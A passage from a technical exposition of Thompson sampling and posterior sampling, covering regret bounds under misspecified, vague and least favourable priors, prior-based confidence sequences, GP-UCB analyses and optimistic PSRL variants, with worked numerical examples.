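The proof rests on a property of the posterior. Let wₜ be the posterior probability of the true model before pull t. Its inverse, 1/wₜ, is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next pull equals its current value. To prove this, write wₜ(η) for the posterior probability of model η and P(x|η) for the probability under η that the chosen arm returns reward x. By Bayes' rule, after reward x

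1/wₜ₊₁ = Σ wₜ(η) P(x|η) / ( wₜ P(x|true) )

where the sum runs over all models η. The reward x occurs with probability P(x|true), which cancels the same factor in the denominator when we take the average:

```
E[ 1/wₜ₊₁ ]  =  (1/wₜ) Σ wₜ(η) Σ P(x|η)
             =  1/wₜ
```

The inner sum over rewards x equals 1 for every model, and the posterior probabilities also sum to 1. The argument works for any number of models and any way of choosing the arm, but it requires every reward that is possible under some model to be possible under the true one. Otherwise the inverse falls on average.

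For example, suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 under the true model and 0.25 under its rival, and otherwise gives 0. Suppose also that the true model has probability w = 0.1 before the pull. A reward of 1 raises that probability to 0.25, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 1/28. The inverse of the probability is then 4 with probability 0.75 and 28 with probability 0.25, so its average is 10, the same as before the pull.

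By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of wₜ, the posterior probability of the truth, never falls below w. The probability that wₜ ever falls to a level b is at most b/w, since otherwise the average of 1/wₜ would exceed 1/w. For example, the chance of it ever falling to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1%. So a low prior hurts mainly because wₜ takes so long to rise, and only rarely because misleading data push it far below its prior value.

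Liu and Li's hard case for small w makes this precise. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability ½ under both models. Arm 1 does so with probability ½ + g under the true model and ½ − g under its rival. Only arm 1 tells the models apart, and Thompson sampling pulls it only when it draws the true model, which happens with probability wₜ. With g = 1/√(8wT), the posterior probability of the truth rises by at most 9w/T per pull on average while it is below 1.5w. The agent therefore spends at least T/21 pulls on average below that level, mostly on the wrong arm, and loses at least

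√(T/w) / (168√2)

The two-state river has the same structure, with resting in the place of arm 2.

When the prior is good, the hard case reverses the roles. Arm 1 gives reward 1 with probability ½ under both models. Arm 2 does so with probability ½ − g under the true model, which makes arm 1 better, but ½ + g under the rival. Only pulls of arm 2 distinguish the models, and the agent pulls it with probability just 1 − wₜ, so it is slow to rule out the rival and keeps pulling the worse arm occasionally. With g = 1/√(8(1 − w)T), the regret is at least √((1 − w)T)/(10√2).

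For the upper bound at small w, Liu and Li follow the posterior until it either rises to 1.5w or falls to a lower level b. Here g is the gap between the arms under the true model. While the posterior is between the two levels, its logarithm rises by at least bg²/16 per pull on average, so the expected regret in this phase is at most of order 1/(bg). By the martingale property, the posterior falls to b with probability at most b/w, and the regret after that is at most gT. Choosing b = √(w/T)/g makes both contributions to the expected regret of order √(T/w). If the posterior reaches 1.5w, the argument repeats from there with bounds about 0.82 times as large, so the bounds for all phases form a geometric series.

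We can compare this with simply dividing a Bayesian bound by w. For w = 0.01 and T = 1,000,000:

| Limit on regret when the true model has prior probability 0.01 | Value |
|---|---|
| Entropy bound with the largest possible entropy, divided by w | 83,300 |
| Entropy bound with the actual entropy, divided by w | 23,700 |
| Liu and Li, √(T/w) without the constant | 10,000 |
| Lower bound for the hardest pair of models | 42 |

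Dividing the bound that keeps the entropy gives a much better result, because the entropy is itself small when w is small. The resulting rate is √(T log(1/w)/w), so Liu and Li's improvement is to remove the logarithm. Their proof has a constant of 1,490s, however, so the divided entropy bound is numerically smaller for any prior one could write down. Their lower bound is the more important contribution because it rules out a better rate.

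### What an informative prior buys and costs

Now let u be the prior probability of the less likely of the two models. Up to constants, regret is at most √(uT) if the likely model is true and √(T/u) if the unlikely one is. For a million pulls:

| Prior probability u of the unlikely model | Regret if the likely model is true | Regret if the unlikely model is true | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
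| 0.1 | 316 | 3,162 | 601 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 199 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 100,000 | 20 |

A more concentrated prior lowers the average regret but raises the regret in the environment to which it gives little probability. The product of the two regrets is T in every row. Each entry uses the worst pair of models for that case, and these pairs differ, so the last column is an upper bound on the average regret.

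Liu and Li describe the same trade-off for EXP4, an algorithm that keeps a weight for each model and was designed for rewards chosen by an adversary. If the prior supplies the initial weights, EXP4's bounds depend on w in the same way as Thompson sampling's, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Li conjecture that no algorithm improves on Thompson sampling's worst-case rates for any range of w, at least with two arms and two models.

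The lower bounds extend to countable sets of models, but they only show that bad sets exist. In the ten-arm example, every small neighbourhood of bandits has a tiny prior probability, yet Thompson sampling with uniform priors learns each arm separately and does well. So a low prior probability for the true environment is harmful mainly if the prior also makes the agent avoid the actions that would correct it.

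### The cost of a slightly wrong prior

A designer may know the distribution of environments approximately, for instance from many earlier tasks of the same kind. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. For mean rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most

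2εT²

less over T pulls than Thompson sampling with the right one. The bound holds for any two priors and any number of arms.

The proof first shows that the two posteriors stay close on average. For a given environment, the data have the same distribution under either prior, so the joint distributions of environment and data differ by ε, just as the priors do. If we draw the data under the right prior and then the environment from the wrong posterior, the resulting joint distribution differs from the wrong one only in the distribution of the data, by at most ε. It therefore differs from the right one by at most 2ε. This difference equals the distance between the posteriors, averaged over data drawn under the right prior, though the distance can be larger for a particular history.

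Each pull therefore differs between the two agents with probability at most 2ε on average, so their histories diverge with probability at most 2εT. If they diverge, their total rewards differ by at most T, so the expected difference is at most 2εT². PSRL draws only once per episode, so the same argument gives 2εHK² for K episodes.

For the Gaussian priors with means 0 and 0.1, ε is only about 0.04, although the density ratio is infinite. Because Gaussian means are unbounded, this case needs a version of the theorem with an extra term for the tails. With bounded rewards and ε = 0.001, the loss over ten pulls is at most 0.2. From 500 pulls on, the bound is at least T and therefore uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that the factor T² is unavoidable for some priors, which give a loss of about εT²/2 when there are many more arms than pulls and ε is well below 1/T.

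These results suit short tasks, and the paper applies them to agents that learn the prior from a sequence of tasks. In a simulation with six correlated arms and ten pulls per task, an agent that learned both the mean and the covariance of the prior earned nearly as much reward as one that was given both. An agent that learned only the mean levelled off at a much lower reward.

A wrong prior may cause a per-period loss that persists however long the agent runs. The per-period regret bound in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) includes a penalty for an imperfect model of the rewards, and this penalty does not shrink as the horizon T grows. The paper argues that the penalty is not a defect of the proof. Frequentist bounds without such a term assume diffuse priors, which make the agent explore each arm enough.

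### Vague priors that differ

A diffuse prior is not always safe. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, study arms whose rewards are Gaussian with unknown mean and unknown variance σ². Their priors are flat in the mean and proportional to (σ²)^(−1−α) in the variance, and statisticians use several of them to express ignorance.

| Prior | α | Frequentist regret of Thompson sampling |
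|---|---|---|
| Uniform in σ² | −1 | Best possible as T grows |
| Uniform in σ | −½ | Best possible as T grows |
| Reference prior | 0 | Above the best possible in some bandits |
| Jeffreys prior | ½ | Grows like a power of T in some bandits |

These priors all have infinite total weight, so no environment can be drawn from them. Bayesian regret under them is therefore undefined, and the Bayesian theorems don't apply.

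A short calculation shows why α = 0 is the dividing line. Suppose the agent already knows the mean of arm 2, and arm 1 is better. The first n rewards of arm 1 may by chance be low and close together. Let D be the sum of their squared deviations from their average. If D is small, the posterior is narrow, and it gives arm 1 only a probability of order D^((n−1)/2+α) of being the better arm. The agent waits for about the inverse of this number of pulls before it tries arm 1 again. Small values of D have a density proportional to D^((n−3)/2), so the expected wait is of order

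∫ D^(−(n−1)/2−α) · D^((n−3)/2) dD = ∫ D^(−1−α) dD

This integral is finite near D = 0 only if α is negative. With the Jeffreys prior and two initial pulls of arm 1, the expected loss grows like √T when each wait is cut off at T. With the reference prior, the expected loss grows like log T. Its constant doesn't depend on the variance of arm 2, whereas the best possible regret vanishes as that variance goes to zero.

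The loss comes from rare runs that go very badly, so Honda and Takemura think these priors may still do well by a criterion that ignores unlikely events.

### When the noise is smaller than the agent assumes

An agent with the right prior can still compute the wrong posterior if it is wrong about the noise. Russo and Van Roy's Bayesian bound for linear bandits is of order d√T, where d is the number of unknown weights. In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) construct cases in which a wrong prior variance or noise variance makes regret grow in proportion to T for a number of rounds exponential in d.

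In one such case, the agent assumes noise of variance 1, but the rewards contain no noise. The weights come in m pairs and are drawn from the standard Gaussian prior that the agent assumes. The agent observes both weights in each pair once, then chooses one to observe again. Because it expects noise, its estimate of a weight is half the observed value after one observation and two thirds after two. It tends to choose the larger weight for the second observation, which therefore raises the estimate more often than it lowers it. On average, the two estimates in a pair add up to 0.054, although the weights average zero.

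This couldn't happen with the right noise variance, because the average of a correct posterior mean equals the prior mean no matter how the agent selects its observations.

From then on, the agent chooses between an action with reward 0 and an action whose mean reward is minus the sum of all the weights, divided by √m. The second action is better half the time. But the small biases add up, and the agent's estimate of the second action's reward averages −0.054√m. With 10,000 pairs, that is −5.4, about six times the standard deviation of the agent's random draws. The agent therefore almost never tries the second action, and the first gives it no new information, so better data has made the agent perform worse. Hamidi and Bayati note that a standard optimistic algorithm for linear bandits doesn't have this problem.

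### When no model is right

If the prior gives zero probability to the true environment and to the environments near it, the partial converses give no guarantee, however long the agent runs. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study Thompson sampling with two arms and two models, both wrong. They classify its long-run behaviour by which model fits each arm's rewards better on average.

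Suppose model X predicts mean rewards of 0.8 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, while model Y predicts 0.4 and 0.8, so arm 1 is optimal under X and arm 2 under Y. Rewards have Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each pull of an arm shifts the posterior, on average, toward the model whose prediction is closer to that arm's true mean.

| True means | Arm 1 favours | Arm 2 favours | Long-run behaviour | Regret per pull |
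|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | X | X | Settles on X and arm 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | X | Y | Settles on X or Y, depending on early luck | 0 or 0.2 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | Y | X | Never settles | 0.033 |

In the second row, the best arm under each model produces data that support that model. If early rewards favour Y, the agent ends up pulling only arm 2 and loses 0.2 per pull. In the third row, the best arm under each model produces data against that model, so the posterior keeps moving between the two models. The log odds of X fall by 0.04 on average with each pull of arm 1 and rise by 0.08 with each pull of arm 2. These changes balance only if arm 1 gets two thirds of the pulls, which gives the regret in the table.

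The agent can also choose the worse arm when one model fits better on both arms. If Y instead predicts means of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.2 for arm 2, and the true means are 0.4 and 0.25, the agent settles on Y and pulls arm 2, although arm 1 is better.

### Least favourable priors

So far we have fixed the prior and varied the environment. If a bound holds for every prior, we can instead choose the prior that is hardest for all algorithms and draw a different kind of conclusion.

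Think of a game in which a designer picks an algorithm, possibly at random, and nature picks an environment. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that the designer can guarantee. If nature instead has to announce a prior first, the designer can choose the best algorithm for that prior. A prior that makes the resulting Bayesian regret as large as possible is called least favourable. Knowing nature's prior can only help the designer, so

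best Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior ≤ minimax regret

Under suitable conditions, minimax regret equals the optimal Bayesian regret under the worst-case prior. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) derives this for a finite set of environments from von Neumann's minimax theorem. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues, 2024) proves it for finite-horizon MDPs whose unknown parameters form a compact set, provided that regret is bounded and each algorithm's regret changes continuously with the parameters. MDPs with finitely many states and actions and rewards of 0 or 1 meet these conditions. The probability of each history is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities, so regret over a fixed number of episodes is continuous.

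A single episode in the two-state river, with p equal to 1/10 or 1/2, can be solved by hand. The least favourable prior assigns probability 0.519 to p = 1/2.

| Behaviour in the episode | Regret if p = 1/10 | Regret if p = 1/2 | Average under the least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest throughout | 0 | 0.7 | 0.363 |
| Swim at step 1 only | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.071 |
| Swim at steps 1 and 2 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.071 |
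| Swim once with probability 0.71, twice with 0.29 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Posterior sampling with this prior | 0.077 | 0.337 | 0.212 |

The mixture in the fourth row has a regret of 0.071 in both rivers, and no algorithm has a lower average under the least favourable prior, so this is the minimax regret. Swimming once and swimming twice are equally good under that prior, but neither is minimax by itself. A best response to the least favourable prior is therefore not necessarily a minimax algorithm.

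Posterior sampling does much worse here. It always follows the best policy for one of the two rivers, so it either rests throughout or swims twice, and never compromises by swimming once. Even with the best prior on these two rivers, which gives p = 1/2 a probability of 0.825, its worst-case regret is 0.122.

Suppose that for every prior φ, PSRL(φ) has Bayesian regret at most B. This includes the least favourable prior, so the minimax regret is at most B, which means that some algorithm has regret at most B, or arbitrarily close to it, in every environment. Goo and Hong's theorem therefore implies that an algorithm with a matching worst-case guarantee exists, and UCBVI was already an example for large T. The theorem doesn't imply that PSRL with any particular prior has this guarantee. Lattimore and Szepesvári obtain their worst-case bound of √(2AT) by the same argument and point out that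 it is not constructive.

Least favourable priors tend to make the arms hard to tell apart. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computed them for small bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. These priors are symmetric across arms and become more concentrated as the number of arms or the weight on future rewards grows.

In some problems, symmetry makes the average regret equal to the worst-case regret. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a linear bandit in which the unknown weight vector has a known length and the agent can choose any action vector of length at most 1. With a uniform prior over directions, rotating the true vector doesn't change the regret of posterior sampling, so every environment has the same regret and a Bayesian bound for this prior is also a worst-case bound. Where environments differ in difficulty, Russo and Van Roy suggest giving the hardest ones more prior weight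 than a uniform prior would.

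## Frequentist guarantees that use a prior

An agent can start from a wrong prior and still have a guarantee for the one environment it faces. To get this guarantee, it can build confidence sets from the prior or sample from a distribution that is deliberately wider than the posterior.

### A confidence set built from a prior

For a coin that lands heads with probability p, consider the ratio of the prior density at p to the posterior density at p. By Bayes' rule,

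ratio(p) = (probability of the data, averaged over the prior) / (probability of the data if p is true)

The ratio is 1 before the first toss. It is a martingale at the true p, by the same calculation as for the inverse posterior probability of the true model.

Ville's inequality (1939) bounds the probability that such a ratio ever grows large. A nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. Likewise, the posterior probability of the true model has at most a 1/20 chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice.

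With probability at least 95%, therefore, the set of all p with a ratio below 20 contains the true p after every toss simultaneously. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, develop this construction for draws from a finite population and note that it works wherever one can compute a posterior. The prior only has to give some weight to every possible value.

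After 16 heads and 4 tails, the set contains every p for which p¹⁶(1 − p)⁴ is more than a twentieth of the sequence's average probability under the prior. For a uniform prior, this average is 1/101,745, and the set runs from 0.474 to 0.970.

| Prior | Average probability of the sequence | 95% credible interval | 95% confidence set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(80, 20) | 1 in 24,000 | 0.72 to 0.87 | 0.53 to 0.95 |
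| Uniform | 1 in 102,000 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.47 to 0.97 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 1 in 627,000 | 0.46 to 0.64 | 0.41 to 0.98 |

The Beta(50, 50) prior conflicts with the data, which puts its credible interval in the wrong place but only makes its confidence set wider. The confidence set keeps its 95% guarantee even if p is 0.8. The uniform prior gives a confidence set about as wide as Hoeffding's interval, which is valid only when the number of tosses is fixed in advance.

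A bad prior widens the set, and this effect shrinks slowly as data accumulate. After 1,600 heads in 2,000 tosses, the set runs from 0.77 to 0.83 with the uniform prior and from 0.73 to 0.86 with Beta(50, 50). Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a uniform prior to anyone with no idea of the true value.

The average probability of the sequence is the product of the predictions for each toss given the earlier ones. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) and *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (2025) show that any forecasting rule can supply these predictions. Better forecasts give smaller sets, but the coverage guarantee holds however bad the forecasts are. The construction also works when an agent chooses its own actions, because the probability of each choice given the past appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the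 ratio and cancels.

### The penalty for a narrow prior in linear bandits

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári used the same idea in 2011 for linear bandits, under the name "method of mixtures". Suppose the d unknown weights θ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance v, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². If the posterior has mean m and covariance Σ, the condition that the ratio stays below 1/δ becomes

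(θ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − m) < 2 log(1/δ) + log( vᵈ / det Σ ) + ‖θ‖²/v

The left-hand side is the squared distance between θ and the posterior mean, measured in posterior standard deviations. The second term on the right is twice the information the data have provided about θ. The last term is the penalty for a prior that puts θ far into its tails. To use the condition, the agent needs an upper bound on ‖θ‖, the length of the weight vector.

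The posterior mean is also the ridge regression estimate, which penalises large weights by λ‖θ‖² with λ = σ²/v. In the regret bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors, the prior therefore appears as a regularisation term equal to √λ times the upper limit on ‖θ‖. Their proof requires only that the noise have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The table gives the size of the set for d = 10, σ = 1, δ = 0.05 and ‖θ‖ ≤ 1, after 10,000 pulls spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions.

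| Prior variance v | Information term | Penalty | Radius in posterior standard deviations | Half-width in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115 | 0.01 | 11.0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 69 | 1 | 8.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 24 | 100 | 11.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.95 |

A 95% credible region has a radius of 4.3 in every row. In the last row this gives a half-width of only 0.04, which is far too small if the prior is wrong. That prior counts as much as 10,000 observations in each direction, compared with 1,000 real ones. If the true weight is 1, the posterior mean is about 0.09, so an interval must extend at least 0.91 above the mean to contain the true weight.

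A narrow prior does help if the weights are known to be small. With ‖θ‖ at most 0.01, the half-width in the last row falls to 0.027, but the guarantee covers only environments with weights that small.

In each round, an optimistic agent that uses these sets loses at most twice the radius times the posterior standard deviation of the chosen action's reward. Summing over rounds as in the earlier proofs gives regret of order d√T for every θ within the limit, which is the minimax rate up to logarithms. The prior affects only the penalty and the logarithm.

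### Two analyses of GP-UCB

The same penalty explains why a Bayesian and a frequentist analysis of one algorithm can cover entirely different environments. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) studies an agent that seeks the maximum of an unknown function f from noisy measurements. The prior is a Gaussian process, under which the values of f at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. A function called the kernel sets the covariances of these values, and so determines how smooth f is likely to be.

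Their algorithm, GP-UCB, measures f at the point with the highest value of

posterior mean + √βₜ × posterior standard deviation

Srinivas and colleagues analyse it both for a function f drawn from the prior and for a fixed f. Let γ_T be the most information that T measurements can provide about f, and let C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²). The prior variance is at most 1 at every point.

| | f drawn from the prior, n candidate points | Fixed f with squared norm at most B |
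|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian with variance σ² | Bounded by σ, mean zero given the past |
| βₜ | 2 log( n t² π² / (6δ) ) | 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ) |
| Regret, with probability at least 1 − δ | √( C T β_T γ_T ) | √( C T β_T γ_T ) |
| Growth, up to logarithms in T | √( T γ_T log n ) | √( B T γ_T ) + γ_T √T |

In the Bayesian analysis, f(x) is Gaussian given the data, so tail bounds are enough, as they are for Lu and Van Roy's intervals. A fixed f has no such distribution, so the proof has to control the accumulated noise in every direction the agent might have explored. The multiplier therefore includes γₜ, much as it includes the information term for linear bandits.

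The formula for a fixed function can give a multiplier more than 150 times the Bayesian one. In one of their simulations, Srinivas and colleagues used 1,000 candidate points, 1,000 measurements, δ = 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.025. The Bayesian multiplier √βₜ reaches 6.9 by the last measurement. Measuring a single point 1,000 times provides 5.3 nats of information, so the formula for a fixed function gives a multiplier of at least 1,100. Even the Bayesian value was larger than necessary, since dividing βₜ by 5 improved the results.

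The norm in the second analysis extends the penalty ‖θ‖²/v to infinitely many weights. If f is a weighted sum of fixed functions whose weights θᵢ have prior variances vᵢ, its squared norm is Σ θᵢ²/vᵢ. When f is drawn from the prior, each term has mean 1, so for the usual kernels the infinite sum diverges with probability 1. Functions drawn from the prior are therefore rougher than any function the second theorem covers, and as Srinivas and colleagues note, neither theorem includes the other. The UCRL2 bound can be averaged over a prior, but averaging the fixed-function bound over this prior gives no finite bound, because B is infinite.

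Later work has reduced both bounds. *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) lists successive results for a fixed f that remove the logarithms from the multiplier but keep the extra factor of √γ_T. It also reports a bound for Gaussian noise that avoids this factor, which would close the gap to the original Bayesian analysis. According to *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025), other algorithms come close to the best possible rate for fixed functions.

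Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, proved that GP-UCB has regret of order √T, up to logarithms, when f is drawn from a Gaussian process prior with a sufficiently smooth kernel. Almost every function drawn from such a prior has a single highest peak that falls away quadratically. GP-UCB soon concentrates its measurements there, and repeated measurements near one point provide much less information than the maximum information gain γ_T. The theorem holds with high probability over the draw of f, but it doesn't bound the average regret, because nobody knows how fast the bound's constants grow for the rare draws with a nearly flat or nearly tied peak.

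Matérn kernels have a parameter ν that controls smoothness. For ν = 5/2 in one dimension, the known growth rates, omitting logarithmic factors, are as follows.

| Function | Result | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the prior | Original analysis with the current bound on γ_T | T^0.58 |
| Drawn from the prior | Iwazaki | T^0.50 |
| Fixed, bounded norm | Standard GP-UCB analysis | T^0.67 |
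| Fixed, bounded norm | Lower bound for every algorithm | T^0.58 |

*Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower bound in its survey of earlier work. For this kernel, better proofs can't remove the whole difference, because every algorithm does worse on some bounded-norm functions than GP-UCB does on typical draws from the prior.

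### Why posterior sampling needs a wider distribution

In a fixed environment, the optimal values of the sampled and true environments no longer cancel on average, so a worst-case proof for posterior sampling needs something to replace that cancellation. Hamidi and Bayati show that for linear bandits it is enough for the sampled optimal value to be at least as high as the true one with some probability q at each pull. The regret bound then scales as 1/√q.

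Ordinary linear Thompson sampling can make q tiny. The estimate of the best action's reward may be too low by about √d posterior standard deviations, while the random draw typically moves it by only one. With d = 25, the draw must raise the estimate by five standard deviations, which happens with probability 3 in 10 million. If the agent multiplies the standard deviation of its draws by 5, this probability rises to 16%. For general d, multiplying by about √d gives a worst-case regret of order d√(dT), up to logarithms, which is √d times the regret of optimistic algorithms.

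Hamidi and Bayati proved that some inflation is necessary in general. Besides their example with misjudged noise, they give one with three fixed actions and a prior whose mean is slightly wrong. It has 120,000 weights with true values around 0.1, and the agent's prior for each is a standard Gaussian. The first action always has a mean reward of 0. The second action's mean reward is minus the sum of the first 40,000 weights, divided by 200, which is about −20. The third action's mean reward is the second's plus the sum of the other 80,000 weights divided by 200, which comes to about +20.

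With probability 1/4, the agent takes the second action first. The poor reward lowers its estimates of the first 40,000 weights, which the third action also depends on. It now estimates the reward of the second and third actions at about −10 each, with a standard deviation of 1.6 for the third. At each later pull, it tries the third action with a probability of about 1 in 8 billion. Otherwise it almost always takes the first action, learns nothing and loses 20.

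Full inflation adds unnecessary regret where this doesn't happen. In a simulation with 50 weights and 100 random actions per round, Hamidi and Bayati inflated the standard deviation by a factor of only 5 as long as the posterior was about equally wide in all directions. The regret was much closer to ordinary Thompson sampling's than to the fully inflated version's.

### Fractional posteriors and thick priors

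Roy and colleagues give inflation a Bayesian interpretation. A fractional posterior raises the likelihood of the data to a power α between 0 and 1, so each observation counts as only a fraction α of one. If the prior variance is also divided by α, a single unknown mean with noise variance 1 has the posterior variance

v / ( α (1 + nv) )

after n observations. The posterior mean stays the same and the variance is larger by a factor of 1/α. The same is true of Gaussian processes, so inflated Thompson sampling is ordinary sampling from a fractional posterior.

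Their regret bound is for bandits with a fixed reward function f and requires a thick prior, meaning one with enough probability near f. For some sequence εₜ, the functions whose predictions for the first t measurements are close to those of f must have prior probability of at least

exp( −D α t εₜ² / 4 )

where D is a constant. The same exponent, D α t εₜ²/4, limits how far the predictions may differ, measured by a Rényi divergence (a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The regret is then at most of order

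√( expected sum of posterior variances ) × √( Σ t εₜ² )

The prior affects the bound through εₜ, which depends on the logarithm of the prior probability near the truth. For the set of ten-armed bandits with prior probability 10⁻¹⁰, dividing a Bayesian bound by that probability multiplies it by 10 billion, whereas the natural logarithm of 10 billion is only about 23.

With a squared exponential kernel, whose functions are infinitely smooth, the stated regret bound is √T times logarithmic factors. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 in one dimension, the bound is about T^0.67, which matches the standard analysis of GP-UCB.

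The theorem also requires α t εₜ² to stay below 1, so that the draws are wide enough to be optimistic. The prior probability near f must then stay above e^(−D/4), even as the neighbourhood shrinks with more measurements. For a single unknown mean, this is possible only if D grows at least like 2 log T, but the theorem treats D as fixed. Its stated rates therefore omit part of the prior's effect on regret.

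### Posterior sampling in MDPs with a worst-case bound

Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, modified PSRL for MDPs of finite diameter D without episodic resets. For each state-action pair, their algorithm draws about S log(SA) sets of transition probabilities from a widened Dirichlet posterior, then plans as if it could choose the most favourable draw for each action. They announced a regret bound of order D√(SAT), which is smaller than UCRL2's by a factor of √S.

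The proof relied on the lemma that Qian and colleagues disputed. That lemma bounds the error in the next state's average value for all value functions at once, without a factor of √S. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) gives a counterexample. With 1,000 equally likely next states and 1,000 visits, on average 37% of the states never appear, so a value function that is 1 on those states and 0 elsewhere has an error of 0.37. The lemma would limit the average error to about 0.12.

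*Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022), the journal version, proves a regret bound of order DS√(AT), the same as UCRL2's. Its argument needs optimism for only one fixed function, the counterpart of V*. Each draw is optimistic for that function with probability of order 1/S, so about S log(SA) draws almost certainly include an optimistic one.

The constants are far from practical. For S = 6, A = 2, T = 1,000,000 and a failure probability of 0.001, the algorithm counts each observed transition as 1/2,500 of a transition. It starts to use the Dirichlet posterior for a state-action pair only after about 232 million visits to that pair, so it never does in a run of a million steps. Before that point, it lowers its estimates of the transition probabilities and adds the removed probability to a randomly chosen next state.

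The algorithm in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* reaches the minimax rate with only a logarithmic number of draws. A sharper lower bound on the tails of the Dirichlet distribution shows that each draw is optimistic with probability at least 7.9%, for any number of states S. With S = 6, A = 2, H = 20, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the algorithm uses 279 draws per state-action pair and step, at least one of which is almost certainly optimistic.

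Its prior puts all its weight on a jump to an imaginary state that gives a reward of 2 per step, twice the highest real reward, and doesn't describe any belief about the environment. In the same example, the prior counts as more than 27,000 observed jumps for every state-action pair and step. Bayes' rule would never move probability away from such a prior, so the algorithm adds the observed transitions to the imaginary ones. The proof fixes the prior's parameters, and the regret bound has no term for the prior. In another paper from 2022, Tiapkin and co-authors used a high quantile of the posterior instead of random draws, as Bayes-UCB does for bandits.

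As of October 2026, unmodified PSRL had no known worst-case frequentist bound, according to *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026). *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) leaves the same question open for continuous states.

Boone and colleagues obtain a different kind of frequentist guarantee with uniform priors and a single draw per episode. Their algorithm uses the draw only to determine whether to explore. If the best policy for the sampled environment is also optimal under the observed frequencies, the agent follows the policy that looks best in the data. Otherwise it follows a fixed exploration policy for that episode. The algorithm also forces a small amount of exploration, which doesn't affect the leading term of the regret.

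If the true environment has a unique best policy and the exploration policy can reach every state-action pair, regret grows at most like a constant times log K. The constant is the regret of one exploration episode divided by the information that episode provides against the hardest alternative to rule out. The alternatives are environments that have a different best policy but look the same as the true environment to an agent following the true best policy.

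In the two-state river with p = 1/10, suppose the exploration policy rests or swims with equal probability at every step. An exploration episode incurs 0.167 regret and contains 1.43 swims on average. The hardest alternatives have p just above the break-even point of 1/8, and each swim provides 0.0030 nats of information against them. The constant is therefore about 0.167 / (1.43 × 0.0030) ≈ 39. It depends on the true p and the exploration policy, but not on the uniform prior.
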